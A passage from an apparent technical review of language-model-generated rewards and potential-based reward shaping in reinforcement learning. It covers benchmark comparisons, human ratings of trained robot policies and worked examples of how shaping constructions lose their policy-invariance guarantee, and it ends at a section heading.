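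There is some evidence that a reward's usefulness changes during training, but no general rule for when to switch rewards. If the effect is real, a search that trains every policy from scratch may reject rewards that would have helped a more experienced agent.

### Do elaborate searches beat simple ones?

The six published methods performed much more alike in BIRD than in earlier comparisons. REvolve did best on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA was ahead. In the comparison by Li, Tan and Wang, REvolve had come fifth of six. No method other than REvolve consistently beat the rest by more than the uncertainty. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than one would expect given that it used about a tenth of the training steps.

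These results depend on the settings. To match the budgets, the researchers gave RF-Agent five rounds instead of its original 11, and Eureka and REvolve batches of eight instead of 16. A method designed for a long search may lose more from such cuts than a simple one. The researchers also used only one model to write the rewards.

They then tested whether a fixed number of Eureka programs works better written in one batch or over many rounds of revision. With 16 programs, this made no difference on seven of the ten Meta-World tasks. On three of the harder tasks, writing all 16 at once gave the worst results, so feedback helped where the first attempts left room for improvement.

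Revision also did not bring the programs closer to the reference reward. The researchers measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores potential-based terms. It is 0 when two rewards have the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the best programs of four methods had an average distance of 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the distance clearly fell in one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. Programs closer to the reference reward did not score better. The search therefore improved the policies without recovering the reference reward. However, the researchers calculated the distance only on steps that a competent policy takes, so it may miss changes that mainly help a policy early in training.

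Wang and colleagues tested what makes revision work by giving the language model less information.

| Information for each revision | Key and door, 8 × 8 | Key in a corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, a list of common faults and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and the list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| No revision, best of three independent programs | 92.3% | 60.1% |

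Most of the benefit came from a fixed list of faults to avoid, which the designer could put in the first prompt. When Wang and colleagues included that list and a full description of the environment, a single program from Haiku succeeded 79% of the time on the first task and 52% on the second. They repeated this with Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and compared each first program with its revised version. The revisions changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, and none of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple tests. A small population search with the same number of model calls and training episodes did as well as the revisions or slightly better.

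The BIRD researchers tested 30 design choices in a similar way, by switching each one on in Eureka, RDA or CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- judging a policy by the checkpoint that earned the most generated reward, instead of the last checkpoint
- summarizing the feedback before giving it to the language model
- using task success as the fitness score
- keeping the last four turns of the conversation in the prompt.

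Even if none of the 30 choices had any effect, one or two might appear to have a clear one by chance, so the evidence for any single choice is weaker than it seems. The 26 choices without a clear effect include some that look important in earlier work. Feedback on each reward component had no clear benefit, although removing it had lowered Eureka's score by more than a quarter in the original experiments. General advice on reward design did not clearly help either, whereas the list of faults did help in the grid worlds. Opus 5's training may already have covered such advice, or the robot tasks may fail for different reasons.

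Simple choices did add up, however. Starting from RDA, the researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks. The last, which they call ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before it writes the code.
- The system judges each policy by the checkpoint that earned the most generated reward.
- The vision-language judge gives scores on a continuous scale.
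- The judge sees numerical data about the robot as well as images.
- The best program stays in place until a new one beats it.

ERA-S is the same except that it ranks programs by the reference reward instead of the judge's scores. To rank all eight methods, the researchers compared every run of one with every run of another on the same task. ERA-S came first and ERA-U second, and this order held when they left out the tasks they had used during development. ERA-S was clearly ahead of REvolve, and ERA-U was clearly ahead of RDA. Results on individual tasks were more mixed. One task was solved by every method. On the remaining 20, ERA-S had the highest average on nine, ERA-U led on three, the two tied on one, and published methods led on seven.

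The recipes may have had an advantage because, like RDA, they start each new policy from the best one so far, while the other methods train from scratch. A policy late in the search can therefore have had several times as much training. This extra training probably doesn't explain the recipes' whole lead, because RDA gets it too, and starting from the best policy was not among the choices that clearly helped.

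### Do the policies do what was meant?

Two of the BIRD paper's authors watched 257 clips of trained policies and rated how fully each policy completed the task and how natural its behaviour looked, without knowing which method had produced it. The table compares the average scores and completion ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the clips rank in the same order by score and by rating.

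| Suite | Average score | Average completion rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The study had only two raters, and both knew its purpose. On the few clips that both rated, they agreed fairly well about completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less about naturalness (0.54). The exact figures could easily change with other raters.

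The weak correlations on the last two suites seem to have opposite causes. On Assistax, the ratings were higher than the scores because raters often couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the person, so the scores may be more accurate there. On HumanoidBench, the ratings were much lower than the scores because the reference reward gives credit for upright, forward movement that the raters did not accept as walking or crawling.

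Of the 67 HumanoidBench policies in the study, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. These policies made the humanoid thrash its limbs as it moved. To check whether the learning algorithm caused this, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. These earned about as much reference reward as the trained policies, so the problem lies in the reference reward. This fits DeepMind's (2020) general argument that such behaviour comes from a misspecified task, not from a flaw in the algorithm.

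In the most worrying example, from Assistax, a policy for scratching an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force. That is roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and would cause severe pain. The policy scored low on a second Assistax measure, which represents the patient's preferences.

In the suites where raters judged naturalness, they gave 75 clips high ratings for completion, and 11 of these (15%) had low ratings for naturalness. The researchers had chosen the clips to cover a range of scores, so 15% isn't an estimate of how often a typical search produces a policy that completes the task unnaturally.

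Using a vision-language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem, because it is least accurate when comparing good policies. Opus 5's ratings of low-scoring policies were as close to the benchmark score as human ratings were, but its ratings of high-scoring policies were off by 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for people. It also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until people noticed and refilmed them.

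### How much can a fitness function filter out?

A fitness function can reject many of the failures above. The agent that walked in circles reached the goal only 5% of the time, so any search that ranks reward programs by success would discard that agent's reward. On Meta-World, where the fitness function directly measures success, the scores agreed well with the human ratings.

This filter fails when the fitness function is wrong. On HumanoidBench, a search that ranks programs by the reference reward would keep a program that taught the robot to hop backwards. Writing more programs wouldn't help, since the search would only get better at finding policies that earn this reward. BIRD predicts that stronger methods will widen the gap between score and natural behaviour unless the search also accounts for naturalness, but it doesn't test this.

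Using the wrong measure can also lead a system to discard good rewards. Wang and colleagues' system warned the language model of reward hacking whenever an agent earned a high reward but rarely succeeded. The MuJoCo running and hopping tasks have no test of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero and gave the warning in every round. The language model then removed parts of the reward that had been working. On the hopping task, agents trained this way reached an average return of 525, while agents trained for the same total time with the environment's own reward reached 882. Replacing the warning with one based on trends in the return stopped the false alarms but did not improve the hopping results.

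In the scratching example, a policy that the reference reward had rated highly did poorly on a measure of the patient's preferences. A designer can run the same kind of check by keeping at least one measure out of the search and testing the final policy on it. For a robot arm that touches people, contact force is an obvious choice because it is easy to record in simulation and hard to judge from a video.

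## When does a constructed potential lose the guarantee?

The 1999 theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so a designer who uses it shouldn't need a fitness function to catch a shaping reward that favors the wrong behaviour. The guarantee depends on two terms cancelling. The agent receives γ times a state's potential when it enters the state, and loses the potential on the next step. If the two amounts don't match after discounting, or if the episode ends before the agent loses the potential, a residue stays in the return. The agent may then gain by changing its behaviour to collect this residue.

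A constructed potential can lose the guarantee if it is non-zero where an episode ends, changes during training, depends on the action, is discounted by the wrong factor in the shaping reward, or depends on past events that the shaping reward treats inconsistently.

### The end of the episode

Over an episode of T steps, the shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀), where x₀ is the first state and x_T the last. Φ(x₀) is the same for every policy that starts in x₀, but the agent can influence γᵀΦ(x_T) by changing where and when the episode ends. The standard remedy, which Grześ (2017) discusses in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. According to Bahrpeyma's summary of the result, an agent that trains without this correction can converge to a different solution.

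Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent in a state with a potential of 0 is one step from each of two exits. The first exit gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0. The second gives no reward, but the potential function assigns it a 5, perhaps because it looks like success. With shaping, the agent receives 1 for taking the first exit and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for taking the second, so it learns to take the second. If both exits have a potential of 0, the agent receives 1 and 0 again.

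Giving every exit the same nonzero potential is safe only if every episode has the same length. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and one exit gives a reward of 1 after one step while another gives 1.5 after three. The slower exit is better in the real task, because its discounted reward is 0.9² × 1.5, or about 1.22. If both exits have a potential of 5, the quick one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the slow one 1.22 + 0.9³ × 5 = 4.86. A shared terminal potential favors earlier exits when it is positive and later ones when it is negative.

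Training a neural network to supply the potential does not make its output zero at the end of an episode. A network that has learned to recognize progress will usually give the goal its highest score, so the designer has to replace that score with zero.

In some tasks the time limit is a real deadline, and a robot that hasn't delivered the part after 500 steps has failed. The final state must then have zero potential, like any other terminal state. But the same position can occur at step 10 and at step 500, so an agent that doesn't observe the time receives an unexplained penalty or bonus wherever it is when the potential changes to zero. This led some agents in Müller and Kudenko's 2025 experiments to revisit the square where an earlier episode had timed out. Including the remaining time in the state removes the ambiguity.

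In other tasks, the time limit exists only so that training can restart from a fresh position. The learner should then treat the last state as if the episode continued, and add γ times its estimate of that state's value to the last reward. That estimate contains −Φ(s′), so multiplying it by γ gives a −γΦ(s′) term that cancels the +γΦ(s′) in the shaping reward. The designer should leave the potential as it is, because setting it to zero would remove only the shaping term and leave a residue of −γΦ(s′).

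If a program treats the time limit as a real end but doesn't set the potential to zero there, the residue shrinks with the length of the episode. In the VLM-PBRS experiments by Müller and Kudenko, episodes end only at fixed limits of 500 steps on Meta-World and 280 in Franka Kitchen. The potential never exceeds 0.9, so at γ = 0.99 this mistake could change the return from the first step by at most 0.006 on Meta-World and 0.054 in Franka Kitchen. In a 20-step episode, it could change that return by up to 0.74. The residue is also larger in returns measured from later steps, reaching up to 0.86 five steps before the limit in either suite.

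Cipollone and colleagues accept this residue on purpose and rely on their second learner to recover the right policy.

### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 proof assumes that the potential stays fixed, but many constructed potentials improve as data come in. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the guarantee to potentials that change. Their shaping reward for the step from x_t to x_{t+1} is

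F = γΦ_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) − Φ_t(x_t),

where Φ_t is the potential function at time t. Each state's potential is the one in force when the agent arrives there, and the agent pays back that same number when it leaves, even if the function has changed in the meantime.

It is easy to get this wrong by computing both terms with the latest function. Suppose that in the corridor, Φ(s1) is 0.5 when the agent arrives from s0, so it receives 0.45. An update then lowers Φ(s1) to 0.2, and the agent pays only 0.2 to go back. The round trip has earned 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, when it should have earned nothing. In general, if each step uses a single version Φ_t for both terms, the residue is

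the sum over t of γᵗ⁺¹ [ Φ_t(x_{t+1}) − Φ_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) ].

The agent gains whenever a state's potential falls while the agent is in it. A potential that only falls can add reward this way until it reaches its minimum, while one that rises and falls could do so indefinitely. Small updates limit the residue, which is at most δγ/(1 − γ) if no single update changes any potential by more than δ. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.99, about as much as a goal reward of 1, but the residue can reach it only if every update favors the agent.

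The fix is to save the number the agent received on arrival and subtract it on the next step. This also helps when a language model scores the states, since it may score the same state differently when asked twice. Purely random differences cancel on average, but reusing the saved score removes them and avoids a second call to the model.

Bahrpeyma cautions that what the theorem covers depends on why the potential changes. If the potential follows a fixed schedule, the guarantee applies to a task whose state includes the time. If it depends on the learner's own value estimates or stored data, he argues that one can claim invariance only for a much larger process whose state includes the learner. Whatever makes the potential change, its intermediate values cancel in the sum along a trajectory, so the agent can't profit within an episode by influencing the updates. His caution matters more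 for learning from the rewards, because a table or network that estimates values from s alone has to track an offset of −Φ_t(s) that keeps changing.

### Replay buffers

A learner that samples randomly from a replay buffer may combine the reward for arriving at a state in one period with the reward for leaving it in another. These rewards may not cancel, even if each was correct when the agent received it.

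Suppose the buffer's steps from s0 into s1 were stored when Φ(s1) was 0.5, and its steps out of s1 were stored when Φ(s1) was 0.2. With the stored rewards, walking to the goal has a return of 0.45 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.17. Shuttling between s0 and s1 forever has a return of 0.27 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.42, so the learner would prefer shuttling. A real buffer would contain steps of both kinds from both periods, which would weaken the effect, and the effect would disappear as the old steps dropped out.

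The program can safely update the stored rewards by recomputing both terms of every reward with the current potential. Entering s1 then gives a reward of 0.18 and leaving gives −0.2, so the discounted total for the round trip is again 0. If the program refreshes only the arrival terms and keeps the old departure terms, the total is 0.18 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.27, which gives the learner a false reason to avoid s1.

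Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 result to justify recomputing the stored rewards in VLM-PBRS. Bahrpeyma objects that their description doesn't make clear whether they refresh both terms, and that if they do, the 2012 theorem isn't the relevant one. In that case, the agent is solving a series of tasks, each with its own fixed potential.

The more natural reading is that their algorithm refreshes both terms. In that case, the objection weakens the argument more than the conclusion. The 1999 theorem covers each task in the series, so they all have the same optimal policies as the base task. Each update changes the offset in the values, and the learner has to adjust to it. This could make training unstable, which neither theorem addresses. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of storing shaped rewards.

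He suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and emptying or reweighting the buffer each time, or limiting how fast the potential can change. These fixes either discard experience or slow the response to new information. Algorithms such as PPO, which train only on recent experience, don't have old steps in a buffer, but their learning target still shifts when the potential changes. Methods that add up the rewards of several consecutive steps before each update also need care. If those steps use different versions of the potential, the value used on arriving at a state must equal the value used on leaving it.

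### Potentials that depend on the action

The similarity potential depends on the action as well as the state. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced potentials of this kind in 2003 as look-ahead advice. The shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action that the agent takes in the next state. The intermediate potentials cancel as before, but the sum from any state onwards now starts with −Φ(s, a) instead of −Φ(s). The agent chooses a, so this term is no longer the same for all its options.

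As Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) explain in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the learned values are lower than the true ones by Φ(s, a), and the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses:

best action in s = the action with the largest Q_shaped(s, a) + Φ(s, a).

Without this correction, good advice can have the opposite of its intended effect. In the corridor, going right from s1 has a true value of 1 and going left has 0.81. If the advice gives a potential of 0.5 to going right and 0 to going left, the shaped values after training are 0.5 for right and 0.81 for left. An agent that picks the larger shaped value goes left, the worse action. Adding the potentials back gives 1 and 0.81, and the agent goes right.

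The correction is simple in Q-learning, where the agent compares action values directly. PPO adjusts the policy without comparing action values, so a designer would have to add Φ(s, a) to the measured return of each action before each update. No correction is needed if the potential depends only on the state.

When an action-dependent potential also changes during training, the term to add back is its current value. Behboudian and colleagues show that an earlier method, which learns such a potential from arbitrary advice, lost the guarantee because it used the initial value instead. The same issue affects the dynamic potential that Suay and colleagues learned from inferred rewards.

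### A different discount factor

The γ in the shaping reward has to be the γ that the agent uses to add up its rewards. Suppose the shaping reward is βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and the task's discount factor is γ. In a task that never ends, with a bounded potential, the discounted sum is

−Φ(x₀) + (β − γ) [ Φ(x₁) + γΦ(x₂) + γ²Φ(x₃) + … ].

The residue is a reward for every state the agent visits, proportional to that state's potential. If β is larger than γ, the agent gains by spending time in states with high potential, and if β is smaller, it gains by avoiding them.

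The most likely mistake is to leave out the discount and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which means β = 1. The undiscounted rewards of a round trip then sum to zero, but the agent gains the potential one step before losing it, and discounting shrinks the later loss. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and Φ(s1) = 3, entering s1 from s0 gives a reward of 3 and returning to s0 gives −3. A round trip from s0 is therefore worth 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3. Shuttling forever is worth 0.3/0.19 = 1.58, which is more than the 3 + 0.9 × (1 − 3) = 1.2 for walking to the goal. With the correct γ in the shaping reward, shuttling is worth 0 and walking to the goal is worth 0.9.

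If the potentials lie between 0 and some maximum, leaving out the discount changes the difference in return between two policies by at most that maximum, so a small potential limits the harm. With Φ(s1) = 0.5, finishing is still the best policy in the corridor.

The parameters ρ in the World Potential Model and λ in HuRL create the same mismatch from the other side. If the shaping reward uses γ and the agent's discount factor is λγ, each step leaves a residue of (1 − λ)γΦ(s′), which is HuRL's extra reward with Φ in place of h. The residue vanishes as λ rises to 1.

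A mismatch can also arise when a program omits the shaping reward on some steps, as in Burden and Kudenko's grid method, which gives shaping rewards only when the agent moves between cells. If the agent stays in a cell for k steps, the method subtracts the cell's potential only when the agent leaves. Because of discounting, the agent keeps a fraction 1 − γᵏ⁻¹ of what it received on entering.

The discount factor used to compute the potential can take any value, because the theorem allows any function of the state as the potential. Cipollone and colleagues could therefore use a lower discount factor for the abstract task than for the grid.

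### Potentials that depend on past events

Sometimes the agent's position doesn't show how far it has come. A robot that has fetched the key, lost it and returned to the start looks the same as one that never left. A potential can take such events into account if they become part of the state. The enlarged state is then a pair (s, g), where g might be the number of subgoals completed, the highest level of progress so far or the instruction the agent is now following. Bahrpeyma points out that a fixed function of this pair is an ordinary static potential, even though its value for a given s changes as g changes. The shaping reward has to be

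F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g),

with the new g′ in the first term.

The agent should also be able to observe g. The shaping rewards along a trajectory cancel even if it can't, but a learner that estimates one value for each s averages over the values of g. The potential included in its estimate for the next state may then differ from the one in the shaping reward, in which case the two don't cancel in the update.

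D-Shape meets both requirements because the agent observes its target and the arrival term uses the new target. FLORA's record of the highest level reached also meets them if the agent can observe that record.

### Subgoal scores from a language model

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (August 2026) proposes a method that doesn't meet the first requirement. A language model writes a plan of up to 12 subgoals. Given a second prompt, the model scores how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, from 0 to 1, and the potential Φ(s, g) is this score times a constant c. When a separate check finds that the subgoal is complete, the plan moves to the next one. The system can also request a revised plan at regular intervals or after a failure. The agent observes the current subgoal, so the enlarged state (s, g) is the right one to use.

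The paper claims that the optimal policies stay the same for any bounded potential, however wrong the scores are. Its shaping reward, however, is

F = γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_t) − Φ(s_t, g_t).

Both terms use the old subgoal g_t, although the agent is already working on g_{t+1} when it takes its next step. The proof treats the sum as if it telescoped, on the grounds that the rule for switching subgoals doesn't affect the argument. The paper does not work out what happens at a switch, but the calculation is short. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) inside each reward gives

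F = [ γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, g_t) ] + γ [ Φ(s_{t+1}, g_t) − Φ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) ].

The first bracket is a proper potential difference on the enlarged state, so its sum telescopes. The second doesn't. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is therefore

γᵀΦ(s_T, g_T) − Φ(s₀, g₀) + the sum over t of γᵗ⁺¹ [ Φ(s_{t+1}, g_t) − Φ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) ].

The last sum is the residue. It is zero on every step where the subgoal stays the same. When the subgoal switches, the old one should score close to 1 because the agent has just completed it, and the new one usually scores low because the agent has made little progress on it, so the residue is close to c before discounting. This gives the agent a bonus of about c for each subgoal it completes, whether or not the subgoal helps with the task.

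In the corridor, this can reward a detour. Add a cell w to the left of s0, and suppose the language model's plan is "go to w" and then "go to the goal", where the first subgoal is useless. Let c = 1 and γ = 0.9, let the first subgoal score 1 in w and 0 elsewhere, and let the second score 0 everywhere, including the terminal state. Walking straight from s0 to the goal takes two steps, while going to w first takes four.

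| | Straight to the goal | By way of w |
|---|---|---|
| Base return | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Return with the old subgoal in both terms | 0.9 | 1.629 |
| Return with the new subgoal in the arrival term | 0.9 | 0.729 |

With the published formula, the detour is the better policy. The step into w earns a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the plan advances before the agent receives the penalty that would offset it.

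The residue also depends on where the agent completes a subgoal. Suppose c = 1 and the agent can finish the first subgoal at either of two locations. The next subgoal already scores 0.8 at one location and 0.1 at the other. Before discounting, the agent gains 0.2 from the switch at the first location and 0.9 at the second, so it has a reason to finish each subgoal where the next one scores lowest.

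These sums can outweigh the base reward. If the agent completes eight subgoals ten steps apart at γ = 0.99 and c = 1, and each new subgoal starts with a score of 0, the total residue is about 5.2. That is much larger than a goal reward of 1, so a shortcut that skipped most of the plan would look much worse than following it. A small c would reduce the problem. Repeated replanning could make it worse, because each new plan adds more subgoals to complete.

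Needless subgoals are a realistic possibility. In a separate test of the planner, Qwen-2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, wrote plans for 20 small grid-world tasks. The plans contained 8 subgoals on average, and 5.3 of them, such as "Turn left to face the wall", matched nothing in the reference plans written by hand. The matching relied on shared words, so some of the 5.3 may have been sensible steps in different words or in finer detail, but the method would reward all of them either way.

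### What the published checks cover

The paper supports its claim with a numerical test in a task much like the corridor. Going forward takes the agent from s0 through s1 to the terminal state s2, and the last step gives a reward of 1. The other action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to s0. With γ = 0.9, the best policy always goes forward and has a value of 0.9 from s0. The test adds each of four potentials separately, and the same policy is best each time.

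This test has no subgoals, so it can't detect the residue from switching. It does give evidence of the first problem, which occurs at the end of the episode. One of the four potentials is 1 in every state, and the best policy's reported value under it is 0.71. That matches a terminal potential of 1, since 0.9 + 0.9² × 1 − 1 = 0.71. With a terminal potential of zero, shaping would subtract Φ(s0) = 1 from the original value of 0.9, giving −0.1. The paper describes the extra term, 0.9² × 1, as a tail that vanishes, but in this two-step episode it is 0.81.

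The best policy doesn't change here because only one of the four policies reaches the terminal state, so a positive terminal potential can only make that policy more attractive. A negative terminal potential can change the best policy. With a terminal potential of −2 and zero elsewhere, always going forward is worth 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72. Forever going forward from s0 and back from s1 is worth −0.47 and becomes the best policy. The model's scores are never negative, but the paper states its result for any bounded potential. With several exits, as in the first example of this section, positive scores can also change the best policy.

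The paper also reports a small training experiment on a key-and-door task in a 6 × 6 grid, but it leaves out the shaping reward because scoring every step would have taken too long. In all three runs, the system never recognized a subgoal as complete because the wording of the plans didn't match the phrases it was checking for. The experiment therefore doesn't test the guarantee. Even with shaping on, the residue from completed subgoals would have been zero because the agent never got past the first one.

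The designer can fix both problems by setting the terminal potential to zero and using g_{t+1} in the arrival term. That would restore the guarantee, but the potential would drop at every switch, and the agent would receive little immediate credit for completing a subgoal. To avoid the drop, the designer can set the potential to c times the number of completed subgoals plus c times the score for the current one. The agent then still receives 0.9 immediately for reaching w, but later shaping rewards cancel this over the rest of the episode, and the detour is worth the correct total of 0.729. The Progress Reward Model of Zhang and colleagues has a potential of this form.

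### Checking a construction

A designer can find most of these faults by adding up the shaping rewards along a few recorded episodes, using the agent's discount factor. If the task has ended and the potential depends only on the state, the total should be exactly −Φ(x₀). In the three-state task above, the total would have been −0.19 instead of −1. Episodes that end in different places, change subgoals often or loop are the most likely to reveal a difference from this total. Bahrpeyma similarly recommends testing for profitable loops and for rewards that leak through terminal states.

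Even when the sum correctly equals −Φ(x₀, a₀), an agent with an action-dependent potential may fail to add the potential back when it chooses actions. The sum also can't show whether a replay buffer combines rewards from different periods, so the designer has to inspect the code that updates the stored rewards.

The table compares the main constructions on the five conditions. "Needs zero" means the designer has to set the terminal potential to zero because the construction doesn't ensure it.

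| Construction | Potential at the end | Changes during training | Depends on the action | Discount factor | Past events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to demonstrations, or their density | Needs zero | No | Yes; add Φ(s, a) back | Matches | None |
| Inferred reward as a fixed potential | Needs zero | No | No | Matches | None |
| Inferred reward as a dynamic potential | Needs zero | Yes | Yes; add the current Φ(s, a) back | Matches | None |
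| D-Shape | Needs zero | No | No | Matches | Target is part of the state |
| FLORA with memory | Needs zero, including bonuses | No | No | Matches | Highest level must be part of the state |
| Abstract values with two learners | Not zero, on purpose; the second learner ignores shaping | No | No | Matches | Automaton state, if any, must be part of the state |
| Abstract values learned online | Needs zero | Yes; save the value at each visit | No | Must match the task's | Subgoal count, if any, must be part of the state |
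| Grid values, with shaping only between cells | Needs zero | No | No | Fails for steps inside a cell | None |
| VLM-PBRS | Zero | Yes; recomputes stored rewards | No | Matches | None |
| Progress Reward Model | Not zero | No | No | Matches | Current subtask, identified from the state |
| World Potential Model | Not zero | No | No | Fails when ρ is below 1 | The agent's record is the state |
| Subgoal scores (August 2026) | Not zero in the published test | Only if repeated scores differ | No | Matches | Fails when the subgoal changes |
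| Reward code, as in Eureka | No potential, so the theorem doesn't apply | – | – | – | – |

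## Can an arbitrary generated reward be made safe for the optimal policy?

The five conditions don't apply to reward code such as Eureka's, because the code replaces the base reward whose optimal policy the guarantee would preserve. Bahrpeyma therefore treats policy invariance as undefined for generated reward programs unless an explicit construction ties them to the original task.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaws in the base reward. Eureka's fitness function for the running humanoid measured only forward speed. If hopping on one leg is the fastest gait, hopping stays optimal under any potential.

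### Keeping the fitness function as the base reward

A designer could restore the guarantee by training on the fitness function and using the generated program only for shaping. In the object-turning task, the base reward would be 1 for each target reached, and the program's rotation score would be the potential. When the program was the whole reward, the best behaviour was to hold the object just outside the target range and collect about 0.99 per step. With the same score as a potential and γ = 0.99, holding the object there gives a shaping reward of −0.0099 per step, so the agent gains nothing by waiting.

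The shaping would reduce the immediate reward for success, though. When the agent reaches a target and the next one is 90 degrees away, the potential drops from 0.99 to 0.05. The shaping reward is then −0.94, which leaves only 0.06 of the success reward of 1. The agent gets the rest back as it turns the object towards the next target. If the target is part of the state, the drop doesn't change which policy is optimal, but it could slow learning.

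The fitness function also has to be usable as a reward. A success test is, because the program can run it on every step, but using the human comparisons in REvolve would require a person to judge every training episode. Even with a success test as the reward, discounting can favor a policy with a lower success rate. Suppose γ is 0.99, and one policy succeeds 90% of the time after 10 steps while another always succeeds after 50. The first has the higher discounted return, at 0.82 against 0.61, and shaping would preserve the preference for it.

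A search like Eureka's would still be useful here, because it could look for the potential that trains the best policy in the time available. A faulty program might slow training, but it could no longer change which policy is optimal, so a stronger learning algorithm would not converge to one that exploits the program's faults.

### Which parts of a program survive as a potential?

Generated programs usually add up several terms, and some of them lose their purpose when they become part of a potential.

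A distance term used as a potential still rewards the agent for moving closer, but it no longer penalises the agent for taking time. Suppose Φ is minus the distance in metres from a robot's gripper to a handle, and γ = 0.99. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 metres gives a shaping reward of 0.104, and moving back gives −0.095. Standing still at 0.4 metres gives 0.004 per step, whereas the same term used as a plain reward would give −0.4.

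An energy penalty no longer discourages energy use once it is converted into potential-based shaping. Energy use depends on the action, so the designer first has to turn it into a property of the state, such as the total energy used so far. Suppose γ = 1, the potential is minus that total, and an arm uses 0.02 units on each of 20 steps. Each step subtracts 0.02 from the reward, but the terminal potential has to be zero, so the last step also adds back the full 0.4. An arm that used more energy would get more back, so its total shaping reward would also be zero. An action-dependent potential doesn't help either, because look-ahead advice requires a correction that removes the penalty from the choice of action.

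The same happens to penalties on dangerous states. Suppose the arm that scratches an itch has a potential of minus the contact force in kilonewtons. At γ = 0.99, pressing with 3 kilonewtons gives a shaping reward of −2.97, and letting go on the next step gives +3, which is worth 2.97 after discounting. The two cancel, so the agent receives no net penalty for hurting the patient. A term that measures progress can therefore go into the potential, but a term meant to discourage a behaviour has to stay outside it.

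### A potential that reproduces any reward

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues tried to avoid this restriction in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, takes any reward G(s, a) and looks for an action-dependent potential whose differences equal it on average:

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = G(s, a).

Rearranging the terms gives Φ(s, a) = −G(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), which is the Bellman equation for the agent's current policy with −G as the reward. The agent can therefore learn Φ as a second table of action values while it learns the task. Suay and colleagues used this method to build their dynamic potential from inferred rewards.

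In the corridor, let G be the bonus of 0.5 for entering s1 from s0, and let the agent walk straight to the goal. The second table converges to −0.5 for going right from s0 and 0 for going right from s1. The shaping reward for entering s1 is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, which equals the bonus.

The 2015 paper claimed that the agent needs no correction when it chooses actions if Φ starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues show that this holds only for the first state and action of a trajectory, because the agent must add back the current potential, not the initial one. In the corridor, once the shaping reward equals the bonus on every step, an agent that applies no correction will learn to shuttle, just as it would with the plain bonus.

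They confirmed this on a 2-by-2 grid, where an "expert" gave a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. Agents using the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, even with much more random exploration. The problem did not show up in the original experiments because they tested only good advice.

Adding the current potential back restored the optimal policy in the small grid, but good advice then made learning slower than no advice. To see why, suppose both tables start at zero, G is 1 for a good action and the second table's learning rate is 0.2. When the agent first tries the action, all potentials are still 0, so the shaping reward is 0 and the shaped value stays at 0, but the potential falls to −0.2. The corrected value is now −0.2, lower than that of an action the agent has never tried, so the agent is less likely to repeat the action that the advice recommends.

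### Advice that fades out

Behboudian and colleagues therefore leave the reward alone. In policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the base reward only, learns Φ from the advice as before, and picks the action with the largest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a).

Because Φ accumulates −G, subtracting Φ favors actions that the advice rewards. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice has no influence, so the agent can converge to an optimal policy if enough training remains.

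Until then, bad advice can still dominate. In the corridor, with the 0.5 bonus as advice and both tables fully learned, the agent prefers shuttling while ξ is above 0.42. At C = 100, this lasts for the first 58 episodes.

In the 2 by 2 grid, PIES found the optimal policy with the bad expert, and with a good one it learned slightly faster than an unshaped agent. The gains were larger in two harder tasks: a 20 by 20 grid, where the advice rewarded moving right or down, towards the goal, and pole balancing, where it rewarded pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C separately for each kind of advice, and the best values in the small grid were 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C that way.

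### Bonuses that the agent pays back

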